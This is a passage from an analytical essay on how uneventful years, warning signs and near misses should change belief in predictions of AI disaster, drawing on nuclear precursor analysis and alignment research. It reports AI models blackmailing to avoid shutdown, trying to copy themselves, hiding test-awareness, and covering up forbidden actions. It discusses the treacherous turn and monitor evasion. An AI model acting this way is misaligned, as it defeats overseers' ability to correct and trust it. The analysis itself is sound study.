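After ten quiet years, the person's credence in the claim as a whole is about 66%, including 56 percentage points on the slow version. If the claim is true, the average remaining wait has grown from 27.5 years to about 44. Bayes' rule requires this increase because the quiet decade has nearly ruled out the fast version, though it can seem suspicious to an onlooker that the forecaster expects the disaster later than before, after it has failed to arrive.

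A forecaster who takes the uneventful years into account must also become less confident and treat the risk as less urgent. Their credence falls modestly, from 80% to 66%, but the probability of a disaster in the next ten years falls by more than half, from 42% to 18%. The second change matters more for anyone deciding what to do this decade.

A forecaster could avoid nearly all of this loss of credence by starting with a version of the argument that has a very long expected wait before failure. With an average wait of a thousand years, ten quiet years would lower a credence of 80% by only about 0.2 percentage points. But the forecaster would then have to put the chance of disaster in the next decade below 1%.

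Muehlhauser and Salamon applied this kind of reasoning to the arrival of AI itself in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They imagined a coin toss each year, starting with the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, to decide whether AI would arrive that year. Nobody knows how the coin is weighted. If it came up "AI" in 10% of years, the probability of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3%, but if it came up in 1% of years, such a long wait would be ordinary. The quiet years were therefore strong evidence against AI being due at any minute, but almost no help in telling whether the wait would be 200 years or two million.

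Muehlhauser and Salamon offered the coin only as a starting point. Counting years is reliable only if the years are alike, and the coin's main defect is that it treats 1960 and 2011 as equally good chances to build AI, although researchers in 2011 had far more computing power.

### Only exposure counts

Uneventful years count against a prediction of failure only to the extent that they included exposure, meaning time or use during which the failure could have occurred. Keeping milk in the fridge for a week, for example, is a poor test of how long it will last on the table. Calendar years are a convenient substitute for exposure when it builds up steadily, as it does for earthquakes, but for technology it usually doesn't.

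*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents an economic model of civilisation's survival. In the model's simplest version, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, not the date, so one year at a dangerous level can add more to the total risk than a century at a safe one.

With AI systems, the natural unit of exposure may be the work they do. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a constant hazard rate to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of a task, so it is more likely to fail at longer tasks. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, the model implies that it will complete 80% of tasks about a third as long. These failures are routine, but the same unit would suit rarer, catastrophic ones. If systems have worked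 for a million hours without an escape, a rate of three escapes per million hours is hard to believe, because it would give only a 5% chance of such a record. A lower rate is still possible, and so is a higher one among more capable systems that have not yet done any of the work.

If a disaster requires a capability that no AI system has reached, no one has yet been exposed to the risk, and quiet years have a likelihood ratio of 1. The survival formula gives the same result if *t* counts only years of exposure. With a hazard rate of 5% per year of exposure, ten calendar years with only two years of exposure lower a credence of 80% to 78%, and ten with none leave it at 80%.

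This makes quiet years much weaker evidence against a threshold prediction such as Yudkowsky and Soares's than against one in which the risk builds up with use. Humanity has spent no time with a superintelligence. An argument from competitive pressure, however, may predict that rushed releases will cause serious accidents well before anyone builds one. Developers have been rushing releases for several years, so exposure to such accidents is already considerable.

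Some risks consist of a single dangerous step. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes "state risks", which last as long as a situation lasts, from "transition risks", which come all at once when the world passes from one situation to another. A graph of survival probability slopes steadily down under a state risk and drops sharply at a transition. We learn nothing about the size of that drop from the quiet years before it, but we learn a great deal from seeing whether people survive it. Suppose someone gives 80% credence to the claim that the first superintelligence has a 90% chance of killing everyone. If people built one and survived, that credence should fall to 29%, a bigger drop than forty quiet years produced in the earlier example.

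A forecaster can use exposure to excuse any quiet year by saying that the systems were not yet capable enough. That may be true, but a forecaster who says today's systems are too weak to cause the disaster cannot also warn that they may cause it this year, and must be able to say roughly which systems would be strong enough. If they keep raising that level after each new system turns out to be harmless, they are losing versions of the claim, just as the employer was losing drawers.

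Often a forecaster doesn't know whether AI has passed the threshold. They can then split the same 80% credence evenly between two possibilities: that systems have been dangerous for the past ten years, with a hazard rate of 5% a year, and that the threshold still lies ahead. The ten quiet years lower the total to about 76%, with about 29 points on the first possibility and 47 on the second. The forecaster is now a little less confident that the danger is real, but somewhat more confident that it hasn't begun yet.

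### When is failure certain in the end?

A failure is certain to happen eventually if its hazard stays at 1% a year, but not if the hazard shrinks fast enough. Quiet years therefore can't always be dismissed, as they commonly are, on the grounds that anything that can go wrong eventually will. If the hazard is 1% a year for the first decade and then halves every decade, the cumulative hazard is 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on, which never exceeds 20%. The probability that the failure ever happens is then 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

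*Survival Strategies* (2008) considers how someone could preserve data indefinitely. If the yearly risk of losing everything shrinks by a constant factor, the total risk over an infinite future can be no greater than the risk of a few years at the original rate. When each year's risk is about 60% of the last, the total is equivalent to about two and a half such years. The owner can reduce the risk by adding copies in different places, and the number of copies does not have to grow exponentially. But if copying cannot reduce one danger, such as a war that would destroy all the copies together, and its yearly chance stays constant, the data will eventually be lost.

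An intermediate case is a hazard rate that falls slowly. Suppose it is 0.1/(10 + *t*) after *t* years, so it starts at 1% a year and falls to half that after ten years and a tenth after ninety. The sum of the yearly rates still grows without limit, so the event is certain to happen eventually. But the probability of getting through the first thousand years is 63%, and through the first million 32%, so a person could correctly call this disaster inevitable and still have no particular reason to worry about it.

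For AI, the claim that failure is eventually certain depends on whether the hazard will fall, and how fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that stopping technological progress does not guarantee safety, because a world that stays at a level of technology with a constant risk above zero will eventually suffer a catastrophe. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Even if 1924 was a safer year, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end badly. On this view, the only hope of a long future is to reach a level of technology at which the hazard keeps shrinking towards zero.

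In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate can rise while a society is poor enough to accept dangerous technologies, then fall as it grows richer and pays to control them. This happens because richer people value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The December 2025 version of their paper concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

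Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is weak on competitive pressure because it assumes that a single planner trades off consumption against safety. Rival developers have no such planner, and each bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so greater wealth might not make them safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted, with little defence, that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger. Their reasoning changes if the danger comes from each new experiment rather than from the resulting state of the world. In that case, getting through a fixed series of risky experiments faster leaves the total risk the same, while stopping before the most dangerous ones would reduce it.

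The simplest assumption that makes failure certain is that the hazard from AI will always stay above some fixed level. Nobody has shown that it must, or that it will fall fast enough to make survival likely. Uneventful years cannot settle the question, because the two possibilities differ mainly in what happens much later.

### Failures that leave nobody to record them

Uneventful years are especially hard to interpret when the predicted failure is human extinction. Anyone able to check the record will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the world was, so a clean record may seem to prove nothing.

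*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives an example with volcanoes. Suppose that in some period there is a 50% chance of a gigantic eruption, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of a hundred such worlds, fifty have no eruption, and people survive in all of them. The other fifty have an eruption, and people survive in five. Historians therefore exist in 55 worlds, and they find an eruption in their past in only five of those. They see eruptions at a rate of one in eleven, when the true rate is one in two, or 5.5 times higher. The gap is larger for deadlier events, and for events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

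Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already made this point about events that would destroy the whole planet, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space. They looked for evidence that survival could not distort, and used the age of the Earth. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. Since the Earth formed rather late, they calculated that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

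Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that no correction is needed, because survival is itself evidence. As the historians say, survivors will tend to have seen unusually few eruptions, which is a reason to raise their estimate above the observed rate. But the historians overlook that people are more likely to survive in a world where eruptions are rare, which is a reason to lower it. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a good guide if the record is long enough.

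Thomas compares the case to a man who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, while a dog that sometimes barks when the coin lands heads lies beside him. The dog doesn't bark. Its silence would be evidence of few heads if the man had not been watching, but he has already counted the heads, so the silence adds no evidence. Thomas then imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have observed the end of human life, and will surely treat humanity's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. An earthling who knows the same facts about the Earth differs from the Martian only in being the earthling, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect an estimate of how often deadly eruptions happen.

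Russian roulette also shows that survival is evidence about risk. Suppose one revolver has bullets in five of its six chambers and another has a bullet in only one. Somebody picks a gun at random, spins the cylinder, pulls the trigger and survives. They must now play again, with either gun. Keeping the same gun gives them a 72% chance of surviving the second round, and switching gives them 28%, because having survived makes it more likely that they picked the gun with one bullet.

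Thomas's argument assumes that we should match our credences to known chances in the ordinary way, and he expects some philosophers to resist this where the event affects how many observers there are. The bias also reappears for someone who assumes that there are very many inhabited planets and reasons as if they were randomly chosen from the observers at exactly our stage of history. But it is hard to say why anyone should choose that group, and Thomas's position seems stronger.

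The dispute matters less for AI than it might appear to. Most of the failures that people predict, such as an AI escaping onto the internet or causing a trillion dollars of damage, would leave plenty of witnesses, so their absence from the record is ordinary evidence. Even for extinction, Thomas's argument implies that quiet years are evidence only about dangers that were present during them. He discusses an estimate of natural risks in which our species' survival for roughly 200,000 years supports an extinction rate of one in a hundred million per year about a million times more strongly than a rate of one in 14,000. That survival is powerful evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, but almost none about capable AI systems, because they have existed for only the last few of those years.

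### "Only the timing was off"

In practice, people rarely use a formula to decide how much a quiet decade should count against a prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years studying what experts do when their predictions fail. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists to forecast political and economic events by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, for example, whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and on average twelve years of experience, did little better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance.

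The main difference was in how they thought. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who pieced together many smaller ones "foxes", after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. The foxes were more accurate. They also changed their beliefs more when an outcome surprised them, by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with about 19% for hedgehogs. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way and became more confident. At these rates, the forecaster who should go from 80% to 66% after ten quiet years would drop eight or nine points as a fox and less than three as a hedgehog.

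Experts who did not change their minds defended their predictions with what Tetlock called belief-system defences. One was that only the timing was wrong and the event would still happen. Another was that the prediction had almost come true. For instance, some experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to hold on to power pointed out that the plotters of the August 1991 coup had come close to saving it. Faulty memory also made it easier for experts to keep their views, since many later believed they had given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

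Any of these explanations can be correct. The Soviet coup might have succeeded, and a forecaster who expects a fault to slip may well be right about everything except the year. But an explanation looks like an excuse when it is used only to protect the forecast. An expert who says "I was almost right" after a near miss should be equally ready to say "I was almost wrong" after a narrow success, yet Tetlock found that experts were much more interested in the cases where they were almost right. Likewise, if slow progress in AI would be a reason to postpone a predicted disaster without doubting it, fast progress without a disaster should be a reason to doubt it.

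It also helps to know what the forecaster believed at the start. Tetlock could tell when his experts had changed their positions because he had their original numbers and dates. Most undated predictions come with no such record, so we can't tell whether the forecaster thought of the slow version only after the fast one had failed.

A forecaster might start with 80% credence in a disaster, all of it on a version with an average wait of five years. After ten quiet years, their credence should be 35%. Instead they say that the average wait is fifty years and that they are still 80% sure. They may have a point about the timing if they overlooked a slower version that deserved half of that 80% from the start. But the calculation should then include that version from the start, and the ten quiet years would still lower their credence to 66%.

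## How much should warning signs and good behaviour count?

People can learn about a predicted AI disaster before it happens by looking for warning signs. These are observations, short of the disaster itself, that are more likely if the argument predicting it is right than if it is wrong.

Suppose someone has a credence of 20% in an argument that AI will escape human control, and asks whether next year's models will try to copy themselves without permission during testing. They give this a probability of 60% if the argument is right. They give it 30% if the argument is wrong, since an ordinary training fault could also cause it. If a model does try, the likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, and their credence rises to 33%. If none does, the ratio is 40/70 and their credence falls to 12.5%. Beforehand, the probability of seeing the sign is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%, or 36%, so the two results again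 average out at the starting point:

0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%.

If seeing a warning sign would make someone more worried that AI will fail, not seeing it must make them less worried. Likewise, an optimist who is reassured when an AI passes a test should be ready to worry if it fails.

Seeing a warning sign can raise credence in the argument more than not seeing it lowers it. If the sign were much rarer, with a probability of 5% if the argument is right and 0.5% if it is wrong, seeing it would raise the credence from 20% to 71%. Not seeing it would lower the credence only to 19.3%, because the sign would be unlikely even if the argument were right.

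How reassuring it is to see no warning sign also depends on whether anyone would notice one. Suppose developers would miss half the cases in the original example. A report of copying would still raise the credence to 33%, but the absence of a report would lower it only to 17%, instead of 12.5%. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why this worries researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If developers rely on written reasoning, a clean record from the newer models should reassure them less.

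How people search for a sign also matters. Suppose a researcher tries ten test scenarios, each with the original probabilities of 60% and 30%, and reports only that at least one of them led a model to copy itself. That report should barely change the credence, because its probability is over 99.9% if the argument is right and 97% if it is wrong. The full count would be far more useful. Six cases out of ten would raise the credence from 20% to 63%, and three out of ten would lower it to 4%. But these figures assume that the ten scenarios are independent, and tests of AI systems are rarely independent.

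### When several signs have one cause

Suppose researchers publish five alarming demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the five are independent, their ratios multiply to 32, and a starting probability of 20% should rise to 89%. But if all five repeat a single finding, the combined ratio is still 2, and the probability should rise only to 33%. A reader who counts each demonstration as new evidence can therefore become nearly certain because of one result.

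Most sets of demonstrations fall in between. To weigh them, one has to estimate how probable each new demonstration was, given the earlier ones. After the first demonstration, the other four might each have a probability of 90% if the argument is right and 80% if it is wrong, because similar models tend to behave similarly either way. The five together would then raise the credence to 44%.

Blackmail experiments illustrate how warning signs in different models may share a cause. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models did this. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had left gaps when the models had to act on their own. They suspect that in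 those situations a model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Other companies' models were presumably trained on much of the same fiction. If that is the cause, blackmail by five of them should count as something closer to one finding than five.

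Reassuring evidence can be just as repetitive. Millions of people talk to copies of the same few models, which their developers trained to be polite. After the first thousand polite conversations, we learn very little from another thousand of the same kind.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case in which good behaviour might be no evidence of safety. An AI whose goals conflict with its makers' might realise that they will shut it down or retrain it if they find out. It therefore cooperates while it is weak, then stops without warning once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn, and imagined it coming after years in which smarter systems caused fewer accidents and people reasonably concluded that smarter AI was safer.

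If an AI with good motives and an AI planning such a turn would both pass every test, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with dragons that people enslave while young. They think it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once fully grown they would "look at each other and nod" and then roast their masters. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody knows how growing up slowly would affect a dragon. As with Microsoft, they expect a middle period in which people can notice problems, and they compare it to genetically engineering increasingly clever humans over many generations.

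Their reply has some force because an AI would need four things to carry out a treacherous turn. It must have aims that outlast its present task, know that its makers could change those aims, recognise when someone is watching, and keep up the pretence without making a mistake. An AI could easily acquire the first two before the others, and it would then try to deceive people and get caught. Unless an AI acquires all four at once, someone who expects a treacherous turn should also expect some clumsy deception beforehand.

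Good behaviour can be some evidence of safety even if a dangerous AI might hide its goals. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to AI being dangerous, split equally between AI that would hide its goals well and AI that would hide them badly. Suppose also that the probability of a year without serious deception is 95% if AI is safe or hides its goals well, and 30% if it hides them badly. After one such year, the probability that AI is dangerous falls from 20% to 14%, and after two it falls to 12%. It can never fall below 11%, because good behaviour is just as likely from AI that hides its goals well as from safe AI.

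Good behaviour that follows warning signs is harder to interpret. If people catch models deceiving them, train them to stop, and then see no more deception, the training may have removed the motive or taught the models to hide it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a way to look beyond a model's behaviour by turning its internal activity into sentences that people can read. When they applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A model can recognise a test without having anything to hide, but its good behaviour in that test is then weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

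In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about the future. These views are consistent if the danger depends on abilities that present models lack. But the worry then has to be based on something other than how present models behave.

### Cookies at the office

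Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is weak evidence that it is, because its developers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". They think many different goals could make an AI enjoy playing a nice character, and that most of those goals would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that one could doubt anybody in the same way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or may be plotting to poison everyone. One could even say that most possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous. But the plot is implausible without specific evidence that the colleague wants to kill people, and they think the same is true of the idea that chatbots are secretly hostile.

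The cookie example is persuasive because we know from long experience that poisoners are rare. Suppose one colleague in ten million is a poisoner who will certainly bring in cookies this month, and one in twenty of the others will bring some too. A poisoner is then twenty times more likely to bring cookies than another colleague is, but the chance that a colleague's cookies are poisoned is still only about 1 in 500,000. Nobody has such experience of superintelligent AI, and the two sides disagree about whether dangerous goals would be rare in it.

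So the lack of specific evidence for a plot supports the argument less than it seems to, since it counts only against AIs that would hide their goals badly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu may be right that we should consider skilful deceivers very unlikely to begin with, but that claim needs a separate defence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from the number of possible goals is no better. There are surely more recipes for poisonous cookies than for safe ones, yet nearly all cookies people bake are safe, because bakers don't pick recipes at random. Training doesn't pick an AI's goals at random either. The number of bad goals that would fit friendly behaviour matters only if training is about as likely to produce those goals as good ones.

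Another difference is that a chatbot is trained to behave well, whereas nobody trained the colleague to bring cookies. If an employer had dismissed everyone who didn't bring cookies, bringing them would be little evidence of generosity. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu could reply that upbringing is a kind of training too, as in their example of lending at interest. The main question is whether training an AI to behave well changes what it is trying to do, or only how it acts in situations like those in its training.

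### Does good behaviour carry over?

Researchers can study this by training a model in one kind of situation and testing it in another. Good behaviour should usually carry over if Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are right about training, but only patchily and unpredictably if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce blackmail and similar misconduct by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment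 harder to detect without much reducing it. In terms of Bayes' rule, it moves the likelihood ratio of a passed test towards 1, which makes the pass weaker evidence of alignment.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Although the AI in these conversations never had to resist temptation itself, training on them worked as well on the tests as the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, helped as well. Together with stories about well-behaved AIs, these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

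Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the narrower kind of training. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Someone who looked only at the blackmail tests would have missed the difference.

Two other studies from 2026 support different views. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes still worked on a test that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This supports the view that developers can correct AIs as they go along. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about the values they were supposed to have,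 then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. The same training in behaviour can therefore produce different motives, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, although here the researchers could influence which motives they got.

By December 2026 Lindsey was writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to favour Yudkowsky and Soares somewhat. So does the number of results that Kutasov and colleagues call surprising, since people who understood how training shapes motives would be surprised less often. But Kutasov and colleagues' best method also worked in situations quite unlike the training, which would be odd if training hardly affected a model's motives. A likelihood ratio close to 1 seems about right for these results together.

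Even much better results would not fully answer the question, because every model in these studies was weak enough for its makers to correct. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. The most informative tests would give a model a real opportunity to misbehave and no reason to think that anyone is watching. A model waiting for a safer chance would have to treat each opportunity as a possible trap, so good behaviour over a long series of such tests would be evidence at least against impatient or careless deceivers.

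Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the strange behaviour of models when users feed them bizarre inputs designed to defeat their safety training. They see this as a preview of how an AI would act in a very different environment. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that nobody will choose a superintelligence's inputs to trip it up. An AI with decent motives might also respond oddly to such inputs, which suggests this evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as well.

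### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

So far the likelihoods have been guesses. Nuclear engineers have a more systematic way to judge how serious a warning is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started a programme for this in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open in that accident, as one had eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without damaging the reactor core there.

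The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Analysts take what went wrong as given, then use a model of the plant's remaining safeguards to calculate the probability that the core would have suffered damage. For example, a storm might cut off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. Suppose the other generator has a 5% chance of failing, a steam-driven pump has a 4% chance, and the crew has a 25% chance of not restoring power in time. If all three would have to fail before the core was damaged, and the failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is

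0.05 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Some faults go unnoticed for months without setting off an emergency. Analysts calculate how much such a fault raised the probability of core damage while it was present. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if that increase is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had a significant precursor in 2002. The NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes how workers were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped over. After clearing away deposits of boric acid, they found a hole in the steel about five inches long and four to five inches wide. At the bottom, only the stainless steel lining remained, about three-eighths of an inch thick. The NRC later put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000,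 a figure that includes other faults at the plant, such as a drain that debris could have blocked. Nobody was hurt, so a simple count of accidents would have missed the event. The NRC rated a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, far higher, at 4 in 10.

Precursors let regulators estimate the risk of accidents that are too rare to count. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts that the first study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these, analysts estimated about one case of severe core damage per 430 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981, after the first changes that followed Three Mile Island, the estimate was one per 6,000 years or so. Nobody could have measured that improvement by counting meltdowns, because the record included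 only one partial meltdown.

The ratings also show why simply counting warnings is a mistake. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. The count also includes some repetition, since one faulty part in an emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania produced two precursors in 2024, one for each reactor.

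A conditional probability is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. Until 2018 the NRC's analyses usually left out earthquakes, so a fault that mattered mainly in an earthquake would have looked harmless. The method measures progress only along known paths to disaster, so it cannot show whether there are others.

### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that unknown paths to failure were the main problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex.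 Perrow based his prediction on the structure of these systems and didn't say when accidents would happen or claim that they would be frequent.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied what researchers call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. Examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The group attributed their success to leaders who put safety first, overlapping backups, crews with the authority to act on what they saw, and constant training. These organisations' good records don't refute Perrow, since he would also expect long periods without a disaster.

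The political scientist Scott Sagan saw that near misses might distinguish the two theories where accidents could not. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined the American nuclear arsenal, which had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. This record seemed to be a success for high reliability, which made it a hard test for Perrow. Sagan searched military records for close calls to see which theory they fit. Backups should have contained the errors, and the organisations should have learned from them, if the Berkeley group was right, whereas Perrow's theory implied interactions that nobody had planned for, some of them caused by the safeguards themselves.

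Sagan found many of the second kind. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun until an officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. The crew had been flying there to confirm whether the station still existed if commanders lost contact with it. If the bomber had hit the station, commanders could have lost contact with both at once and suspected a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame had kept the military from learning much from its errors.

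Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that good organisations could prevent every accident. One can also read each close call in two ways, because the safeguards nearly failed but something stopped the disaster. The important questions are how much protection was left and whether it was there by design or by luck. At Volk Field, the remaining protection was one officer in a car.

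Conditional probabilities would also let near misses count against the pessimists. Suppose historians found fifty independent close calls and gave each a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. The probability of getting through all fifty without a war would be about 0.5%, so those estimates would almost certainly be too high. A long list of near misses without a disaster is evidence of danger, but past a certain length it is also evidence that the last safeguards are stronger than they look.

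Critics have called Perrow's theory untestable, partly because, like other undated predictions, it is compatible with any number of years without an accident. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow had also given no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. An analyst can therefore wait until a system has failed before classifying it as complex and tightly coupled. Perrow attributed several famous disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to bad management rather than the structure of the system, so even a catastrophe need not count as a test of the theory.

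Sagan avoided part of this problem by asking what the theory implied about events short of war. Going further would mean first rating many systems for complexity and coupling, then checking whether those with high ratings had more accidents for the same amount of use. That would test whether the two features raise the risk, but it wouldn't show that an accident is inevitable.

### What AI incident records would need

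AI companies have begun to publish incidents involving their own systems. Anthropic's research page *Alignment* lists an October 2026 report with examples of unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other systems attacked the computers of real people and organisations, or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. These cases prove that such failures occur, but we can't tell from a collection of examples how often they occur or how close any of them came to something worse.

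The NRC could do better partly because it gets nearly all the relevant reports. Sattison explains that the law requires plants to report every failure of a safety function in a standard format. Inspectors work permanently at each site and would notice an omission, and the penalties for failing to report are severe. An AI record would need similar rules, because if companies choose which incidents to publish, a year with few reported incidents might mean only that they published less.

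It would also need to include exposure, such as the number of hours AI agents worked. It should separate tests from ordinary use, and researchers should report how many scenarios they tried, including those in which nothing went wrong.

The conditional probability would be the hardest part to estimate. Nobody has a model of how humans would be disempowered that both sides would accept, but engineers could begin with a narrower outcome, such as an AI copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control. The AI would have to obtain a password, get past network limits and remain unnoticed until the copy was complete. If a model obtained the password and stopped there, analysts could estimate the chance that the other barriers would have failed. They should also record what stopped the model, since an alarm that worked as planned is more reassuring than an employee noticing by chance.

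Definitions would have to stay fixed, or analysts would have to re-rate old incidents whenever the definitions changed. Sattison warns that the nuclear programme altered its criteria and models so often that its reports cannot be used to determine overall trends in risk. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because companies replace their AI models within months, while a reactor runs for decades. Analysts would also need to group incidents by cause, so that they did not count one training fault in a thousand copies of a model as a thousand separate warnings.

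Even a record like this would have a weakness that the nuclear one does not. Rust can stay hidden under boric acid for years, but it doesn't behave differently when an inspector arrives, as a capable AI might. The most dangerous system could therefore have the cleanest incident record, unless the record included evidence that the AI cannot easily stage, such as readings of its internal activity and checks it cannot recognise.

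## Does instrumental convergence make predictions that could fail?

Whether warning signs are evidence for or against instrumental convergence depends on what the thesis predicts. An early statement of it, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", such as to understand their own workings and to improve themselves. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

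That qualification makes drives hard to test for in commercial models. Companies train these models to accept correction, so if one lets people switch it off, a believer can say that its training counteracted the drive. But the drive should show up in similar models without this training. If it doesn't, that is evidence against Omohundro's claim.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard form. He paired it with the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. If so, we can't infer an AI's goals from its intelligence. But we may still be able to predict some of its means, because a few things raise the chance of reaching almost any goal. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology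 and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill in tax returns, but most do it because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of their other aims.

Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence makes some predictions that a simple survival instinct would not. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its goal lies in the future and it could help achieve that goal. Software that can make exact copies of itself may not care which copy keeps running, but it should care whether the copies keep its goals. An AI that reasons this way should object more to retraining than to a shutdown after which an identical copy takes over. If models objected more to the shutdown, they would more likely be imitating the human fear of death.

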